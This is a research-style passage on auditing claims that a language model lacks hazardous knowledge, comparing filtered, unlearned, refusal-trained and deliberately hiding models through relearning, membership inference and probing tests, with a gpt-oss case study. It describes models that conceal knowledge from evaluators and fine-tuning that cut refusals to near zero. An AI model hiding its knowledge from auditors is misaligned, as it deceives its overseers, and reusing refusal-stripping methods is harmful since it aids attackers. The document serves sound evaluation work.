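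### Never-taught models that seem to relearn

Relearning tests also need a never-taught model for comparison, because such a model can appear to recover knowledge it never had. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, show this with image classifiers. They generated random values for a model's last hidden layer and kept the ones the model classified with little confidence. They labeled these as the missing class and retrained only the output layer, without using any pictures of the class.

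They ran this on models never trained on the class. Before the retraining, these models recognized none of its pictures. Afterwards they recognized an average of 33% in one image collection, 39% in another and 47% in a third. This is probably because a classifier never trained on birds makes uncertain predictions about pictures of them. Once it is retrained to label uncertain cases "bird", it labels many bird pictures correctly.

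In the collection where the never-taught models reached 33%, models altered with an unlearning method called SCRUB also reached 33%. Without the comparison, SCRUB's score would have looked like hidden knowledge returning. Models altered with another method, Bad Teacher, reached 96%, which is much better evidence that some knowledge remained. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the never-taught model's relearning score from the suspect model's.

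*Erased, but Not Gone* retrained its classifiers on five pictures of the forgotten class. Seven of the ten never-taught models reached 90% accuracy on the class, after 44 to 48 passes through the training pictures. Models altered with a method called SSD needed only 25 to 35 passes, which distinguished them from the never-taught models. Models altered with another method, Amnesiac, never reached 90%, and neither did the other three never-taught models. Amnesiac appears to succeed on this test, but its models fell outside the never-taught range on all six of the study's internal measures.

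Relearning can even be slower in unlearned models than in never-taught ones. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) tested image-generating models that had unlearned either the handwritten digit 1 or men's faces. They trained each model for 50 steps on 20 images of what it had unlearned, then divided the increase in how often it generated such images by the increase for a never-taught model.

For digits, every unlearned model scored between 0 and 0.32, so the never-taught model relearned at least three times as much. For faces, every unlearned model scored between 1.33 and 1.53. Four of the methods were used in both experiments, so the difference came more from the images than from the methods. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated images, but within each experiment all the unlearned models scored on the same side of the never-taught model.

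Mandal and Gottwald take the slow return of the digit as a sign that the models had really forgotten it. But a model that relearns the digit only a third as much as a never-taught model learns it isn't behaving as if it had never been taught. Unlearning may have made it resistant to relearning, as gradient ascent during pretraining did in the medical experiments. The score of 0 is even less informative, because gradient ascent had damaged that model so badly that its images were unrecognizable.

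Relearning speed can reveal a good deal about a model's earlier training when there is a matched model to compare it with. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that were trained on German early on and then switched to another language. They later relearned German faster than models with no earlier German training learned it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the contribution of the earliest layers, which suggests that those layers held the traces of German.

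The advantage can also be small. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught 576 invented facts to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each fact, one copy learned the correct answer, another learned a wrong answer, and a control copy saw the same names and answers but never the right pairing. Zhou rotated the facts between these roles so that differences in difficulty would cancel out. All the copies then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones. They then relearned each old fact separately.

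With all three seeds, the copies that had learned the correct answers relearned them faster than the controls learned them. Copies that had learned wrong answers had no such advantage, so practice with the questions alone doesn't explain it. The correctly taught copies hadn't forgotten everything, so they started ahead, but their advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this. The experiment tested ordinary forgetting, and deliberate unlearning may leave larger or smaller traces.

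The model relearned forgotten facts in about 18% fewer training steps than it needed to learn facts it had never seen. If a forgotten fact takes 10 steps to relearn, a new one takes about 12. An evaluator who sees only the 10 steps cannot tell whether the fact was forgotten or new.

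## What evaluators can conclude with each kind of access

Most outside evaluators have no reference model that was never taught the hazardous knowledge, and many don't have the weights either, so what they can conclude depends on the access the developer gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls access black-box when an auditor can only send prompts and read replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as word probabilities, and white-box access adds the weights and the freedom to fine-tune. The paper treats information about how the developer made the system, including its training data, as a separate kind called outside-the-box access.

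The table shows what each test should find in the four kinds of model. The entries for filtered and unlearned models are based mostly on the experiments described so far. The entries for models trained to hide what they know are mostly expectations, because researchers have tested few such models.

| Test, with the access it needs | Filtered | Unlearned | Refusal-trained | Trained to hide | What it can separate |
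|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions (questions only) | Wrong answers | Wrong answers, sometimes gibberish | Refusals | Wrong answers | Very little |
| Prompts that get past refusals (questions only) | Still wrong | Usually still wrong | Right answers | Usually still wrong | Refusal-trained from the other three |
| Questions with the answer in a passage (questions only) | Right answers | Wrong after circuit breaking, perhaps right after NPO | Right answers, unless it refuses | Could be either | Filtered from circuit-broken |
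| Forced choice between options (word probabilities) | Near chance | Near chance | High score | Low, perhaps below chance | Refusal-trained from the other three |
| Loss on text about the subject (word probabilities) | Somewhat raised | Very high after RMU, perhaps normal after other methods | Normal | Probably normal | RMU from the other three |
| Unrelated fine-tuning (fine-tuning) | Flat score | Usually a rise | High from the start | Perhaps flat | Filtered from ordinary unlearned |
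| Training on some target facts, testing on others (fine-tuning) | Little change | Usually a large rise | High from the start | Probably a large rise | Filtered from unlearned and from hidden |
| Linear probe with a control (weights) | Near the control | Often near the control | Above the control | Probably above the control | Filtered from refusal-trained and from hidden |

Most evidence that a model was filtered consists of tests that find nothing, because a filtered model has neither the knowledge nor any sign of suppression. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same tests also find nothing in the other three kinds of model. Training a model on some target facts and testing it on others comes closest to separating filtered models from the rest, but this test largely failed against Qian and colleagues' staged unlearning when the training text consisted of quiz questions.

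Developers can also combine methods. A model with filtered data and refusal training will refuse in conversation and score near chance on forced-choice questions. A model with filtered data and circuit breaking will fail the passage test, although it has very little hazardous knowledge for the circuit breaking to suppress.

### Questions alone

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access. An auditor can easily query an AI system repeatedly, the same method works on any kind of model, and the replies show how the system would behave in practice. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than handing over the weights.

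Evaluators can refute a claim that a model lacks hazardous knowledge just by asking it questions. If it gives specific, correct answers that it could not have guessed or worked out, it has the knowledge, whatever its developer did to the training data. Rewording a question may be enough to get such an answer from a model trained to refuse. A score that stays well below chance can reveal that a model is avoiding right answers, and gibberish on only one subject is good evidence that someone altered the model.

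One problem with relying on questions is that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Casper and colleagues argue that a finite set of queries can show that a failure exists but can't rule out failures without further assumptions. The results also depend on which questions the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows those questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. An auditor who sees only the finished product also can't test the model separately from the filters around it.

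These objections apply to audits in general, but they are more serious for a claim of ignorance. An evaluator looking for dangerous answers succeeds by finding one, but if a model really never learned a subject, an evaluator checking that claim gets only wrong answers and refusals, and would get many of the same replies from an unlearned model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* presents black-box access as a minimum and leaves open when an auditor needs more, but an evaluator who has to distinguish filtering from unlearning almost always will.

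Even a forced-choice test usually needs word probabilities, because a chat service that returns only text lets the model decline to pick an option.

### Was a particular text in the training data?

With word probabilities, an evaluator can also try membership inference, which tests whether a model trained on a particular text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original version, in which the tester trains several imitations of the model, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the real model resembles. This takes far too much computation for a large language model, so most tests instead rely on the fact that a model usually predicts a text it trained on slightly better than a similar text it didn't. The difference shrinks as models and datasets grow and developers make fewer passes through the data.

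Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, tested Pythia-6.9B on scientific papers. Because the model's training data is public, they knew which papers it had trained on. They split each paper into eight passages and used several measures of how well the model predicted each one, such as the average log-probability of the passage's least likely tokens. A logistic regression, fitted to papers known to be in or out of the training data, combined these measures into one score. They then compared each passage with passages the model had never seen. A few passages that strongly suggested training could outweigh many ordinary ones, since a model may remember only parts of a paper.

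*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't need the probabilities. The model predicts the next token at chosen points in a document, once with only the preceding text and once with similar documents placed before that text. Similar documents usually help a model predict unfamiliar text, but they help less, and often interfere, if the model has memorized the text. The table gives the error rates of both methods on pretraining data.

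| Study | What the test judges | Unseen texts wrongly flagged | Training texts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | One scientific paper | 1% | 15.6% |
| Niu and colleagues | One scientific paper | 5% | 23.0% |
| Lau and colleagues | One document | 5% | 17.3% |
| Lau and colleagues | A whole dataset | 9 of 179 | 116 of 129 |

Whole datasets are much easier to detect because many weak signals add up. The test ranked a training dataset above an unseen one 95% of the time. But most of the unseen datasets were newer than the training data, and newer text differs in other ways. A classifier given only the documents, with no access to a model, ranked them correctly 72% of the time. To remove this problem, Lau and colleagues chose datasets at random and fine-tuned models on them. The test then ranked a dataset used for fine-tuning above an unseen one 86% of the time.

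The method did not work on commercial models. When prompts had no added documents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 replied as an assistant about 93% of the time instead of continuing the text, which made their results unusable. For the DeepSeek and Kimi models, texts that were probably in the training data scored about the same as texts from 2026.

Checking a filter is also difficult because the texts it missed may be rare. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 papers on a hazardous subject, and the filter let 10 of them into the training data. At the 1% setting of Niu and colleagues, the test will find one or two of the 10 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990, so only about one flag in seven will be right. The test would also flag about 10 papers if the filter had missed nothing, so the evaluator could not tell the two cases apart.

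*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an average error rate gives no guarantee about any single text. Niu and colleagues therefore also used a stricter procedure, which lists the texts it identifies as training data and limits the expected share of wrong entries to 10%. Even when Pythia had trained on every paper in a collection, the list included only 11% to 13% of them.

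Detecting that a collection contained some training papers was easier than identifying which ones. When half of the papers were from the training data, the test flagged about 75% of collections of 30 papers and every collection of 100. The test is much less sensitive when only a few of the texts are from the training data. In an experiment with fine-tuning data, it flagged only 9% to 26% of collections in which a tenth of the documents came from that data, even though the model had trained on each document ten times. By design, the test also flags up to 5% of collections that contain no training documents.

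Flagged text can still refute a claim of thorough filtering. If the filter had missed 500 of the 1,000 papers, the evaluator would expect about 83 flags instead of 10, with 78 of them correct. But the comparison papers must resemble the suspect ones. In an experiment with medical records, a comparison set with too many long answers pushed the share of wrong accusations above the 10% limit in one setting. An evaluator who compares old virology papers with ones published after the model's release could make a similar mistake.

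A negative result can't confirm the claim, because the test misses most training texts. Unlearning probably makes the test miss more of them, because it can greatly raise the loss on the target subject and so make papers the model was trained on look new. Neither study tested this. The model may also have learned the same facts from documents the evaluator didn't check.

### How far a flat score should move an evaluator

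Unrelated fine-tuning addresses suppression more directly. To see how much a flat score is worth, take an illustrative case with invented probabilities. An evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model is filtered or unlearned, fine-tunes it on unrelated text and sees no recovery. Suppose this happens with 95% of filtered models and 10% of models unlearned by ordinary methods. The evaluator multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two figures:

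odds of filtered to unlearned = 1 × (0.95 / 0.10) = 9.5

Odds of 9.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 9.5/10.5, or about 90%, that the model is filtered.

Now suppose the developer may have used a method designed to survive further training, so that an unlearned model would stay flat 80% of the time. The same measurement then gives odds of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1, and the probability that the model is filtered is only about 54%. The result differs only because the evaluator's opinion of the developer's methods has changed.

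An evaluator will usually be somewhere in between. If one unlearned model in five had durable suppression, the chance of a flat score from an unlearned model would be

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.24,

and the probability of filtering would be 0.95/(0.95 + 0.24), or about 80%.

A rise in the score is more robust evidence. It lowers the probability of filtering to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%, under the first assumption, and to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%, under the assumption of durable suppression. If the score rises, an evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the knowledge was suppressed rather than filtered out, even without knowing much about the developer.

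Repeating the test with other unrelated texts adds less evidence than the formula would give, because the results are not independent. Suppression that survives training on school mathematics is more likely to survive training on news articles too. If the results were independent, three flat scores would raise the odds to 9.5³, or about 857 to 1. The later tests are still worth running, because Yoon and colleagues found that some texts bring back far more knowledge than others.

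The calculation also leaves out models that hide the subject on purpose. If the evaluator started by treating filtering, ordinary unlearning and deliberate hiding as equally likely, and a hiding model's score stayed flat 80% of the time, the probability of filtering after a flat score would be 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10 + 0.80), or 51%. To reduce that uncertainty, the evaluator would have to fine-tune the model on part of the suspected subject and test it on the rest.

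All these figures would be more useful if someone measured them. *Deep Ignorance* found that its filtered models' scores stayed flat and ordinary circuit breaking wore off, but it tested only a few models, all with one architecture. No study has put a large and varied set of filtered and unlearned models through the same training.

### Weights, earlier versions and never-taught references

An evaluator who has the weights can fine-tune the model with many learning rates and training texts, without anyone intervening afterwards. If the model's score on hazardous knowledge still stays flat, that is more convincing evidence that it never learned the knowledge.

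Access to activations gives only limited support to a claim of ignorance, because probes can miss suppressed knowledge. Probes on RMU models found almost nothing, yet fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples brought most of the answers back. Casper and colleagues suggest that a classifier's failure to find information in a model's internal representations is stronger evidence than any set of replies that the model won't act on that information. This may be true of an unaltered model, but the RMU results show that it doesn't hold when knowledge has been suppressed.

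With an earlier version of the same model, an evaluator can establish that the model once learned the hazardous material, without needing a recovery curve, but can't establish that it never did. If the version from the end of pretraining answers the questions and the released one doesn't, the model learned the material and something later suppressed or removed it. If the earlier version also fails, unlearning after pretraining doesn't explain the failure, which leaves filtering, suppression during pretraining as in *DETER*, or an ordinary lack of training on the subject. The evaluator has to trust that the earlier version is what the developer says it is.

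A reference model that was never taught the hazardous knowledge shows what results to expect from a model without it, but the evaluator still has to choose the right measurements. Yang and Yeung picked the unlearned models that were closest to the reference on the sentences used in training. The loss of those models on new phrasings of the same facts differed from the reference's by an average of 5.17.

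At moderate cost, developers could train two small models for evaluators to compare, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The comparison would show what the filter does at that size, but not whether the developer used it on the released model's training data.

To check that, someone has to examine the training data. Casper and colleagues describe ways to do this while the data stays under the developer's control. Auditors could work at the developer's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites, or submit programs that the developer runs on its own servers. An auditor could then search the final training set for the target documents instead of inferring their absence from the model's behavior.

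### gpt-oss: a filtered model with public weights

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o. It also trained the models to refuse harmful requests.

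Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model. They imagined an attacker who had good engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They worked at OpenAI and used its own reinforcement learning tools. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without lowering its general abilities. They then trained it to use a web browser and to answer biology questions from several collections, including the WMDP biology and chemistry sets.

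The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other internal biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold for biology, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model was too. The model generally did somewhat better than other open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same training, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with them.

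In outside tests on four of its benchmarks, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. According to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio's wider assessment, which also included manual testing, placed the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang also reviewed the fine-tuning method. They saw a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the fine-tuning data, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. Their review makes the capability results more credible, but they did not audit the pretraining data.

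The study is good evidence of what an attacker could get from gpt-oss with this kind of training, but it is little evidence of whether the model ever learned the filtered material. The fine-tuned model stopped refusing, could look things up, and had trained on biology questions, all of which could improve its score without any suppressed knowledge. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to browsing and the lack of refusals. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, and the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts. In cybersecurity, where the model had not refused and browsing rarely helped, similar training barely improved the results.

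OpenAI had also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, an earlier model that scores about the same on general benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it did not. They suggest that an attacker may therefore not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

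That inference is uncertain. The comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the amount of biology text, which still leaves a model plenty to learn common facts from. Removing the rare documents that contain a hazardous detail could have a very different effect. The two models may also differ in other ways that matter for biology. Wallace and colleagues did not try adding the filtered documents back in further pretraining, which they acknowledge might improve the model more than their method did.

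gpt-oss also has a good deal of knowledge close to the filtered subject. On the multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge, every model that OpenAI tested, including gpt-oss, beat the 63% that marks the 80th percentile of experts. The strongly filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were near chance on cloze questions. The tests are different, and some of the models could browse the web, but an evaluator would have no reason to describe gpt-oss as ignorant of biology. OpenAI's statement about filtering can still be true.

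Anyone can download gpt-oss and run tests for signs that it once learned hazardous knowledge. An evaluator could give it WMDP cloze questions without a browser, fine-tune it on unrelated text, and check whether its score rises. They could also run membership inference, using papers published after the model's June 2024 knowledge cutoff as examples of text it wasn't trained on. No public version of gpt-oss was trained on unfiltered data, so a low score on a specialist topic would be hard to attribute to the filter.

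### An order of tests

It makes sense to run the least demanding tests first, since a clear positive result can make the rest unnecessary. If the model answers specialist questions correctly, evaluators don't need to fine-tune it to find out whether it has the knowledge. They should write new questions and keep them secret until the test. Each test should also include questions on an equally difficult harmless subject.

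The evaluator should try the whole procedure on models with known training histories before testing the suspect model. The Deep Ignorance models are public and include filtered, unfiltered and circuit-broken versions. The procedure needs correcting if it classifies a filtered model as having learned the hazardous knowledge, or a circuit-broken model as never having learned it.

The table gives an order and the strongest wording that each result would usually justify.

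| Test | Wording if it finds something | Wording if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New questions, with forced choice and cloze scoring where possible | The model has knowledge of this subject. | The model did not show this knowledge when questioned. |
| 2. Scores below chance, after checks for option order and length | The model recognizes some right answers and avoids them. | There is no sign that the model avoids right answers. |
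| 3. Questions with a passage, and loss on text about the subject | Something interferes with how the model processes this subject. | The model processes this subject normally, which does not rule out hidden knowledge. |
| 4. Membership inference on a collection of documents | The training data probably included some of these documents. | The test did not detect these documents and could easily have missed them. |
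| 5. Fine-tuning on several unrelated texts | The model had suppressed knowledge of this subject. | The model shows no suppression of the kinds that this training undoes. |
| 6. Fine-tuning on some target facts and testing on others | The model already had knowledge of facts that it was not retrained on. | Retraining on some facts did not bring out others. |
| 7. Linear probes, compared with a control | The activations contain information about the answers beyond what the control explains. | The probe found no such information, which is weak evidence of ignorance. |

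A positive result in the first row refutes the claim that the model lacks the knowledge, but not the claim that the developer filtered the data, because filters miss documents and models can infer facts from what remains. In the fifth and sixth rows, a rise counts as evidence only if it clearly exceeds the rise in a model that was never taught the knowledge, or at least in a filtered model of similar size.

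Evaluators would fine-tune the model on a full set of papers about the subject last, if at all. This can show how much effort an attacker would need, which matters when deciding whether to release the weights, but it is weak evidence about whether the model had ever learned the subject.

If a model passes all seven tests, an evaluator can fairly report that the results are consistent with filtering, that they make ordinary RMU or circuit breaking unlikely, and that they don't exclude suppression designed to survive further training. The evaluator could also include the developer's statement that it filtered the data, making clear that this is not a finding of the evaluation.

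Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. If a model's score stays flat after fine-tuning, the audit report should therefore name the training texts, learning rates and number of steps, and give the scores of a known filtered model and a known unlearned model after the same training.
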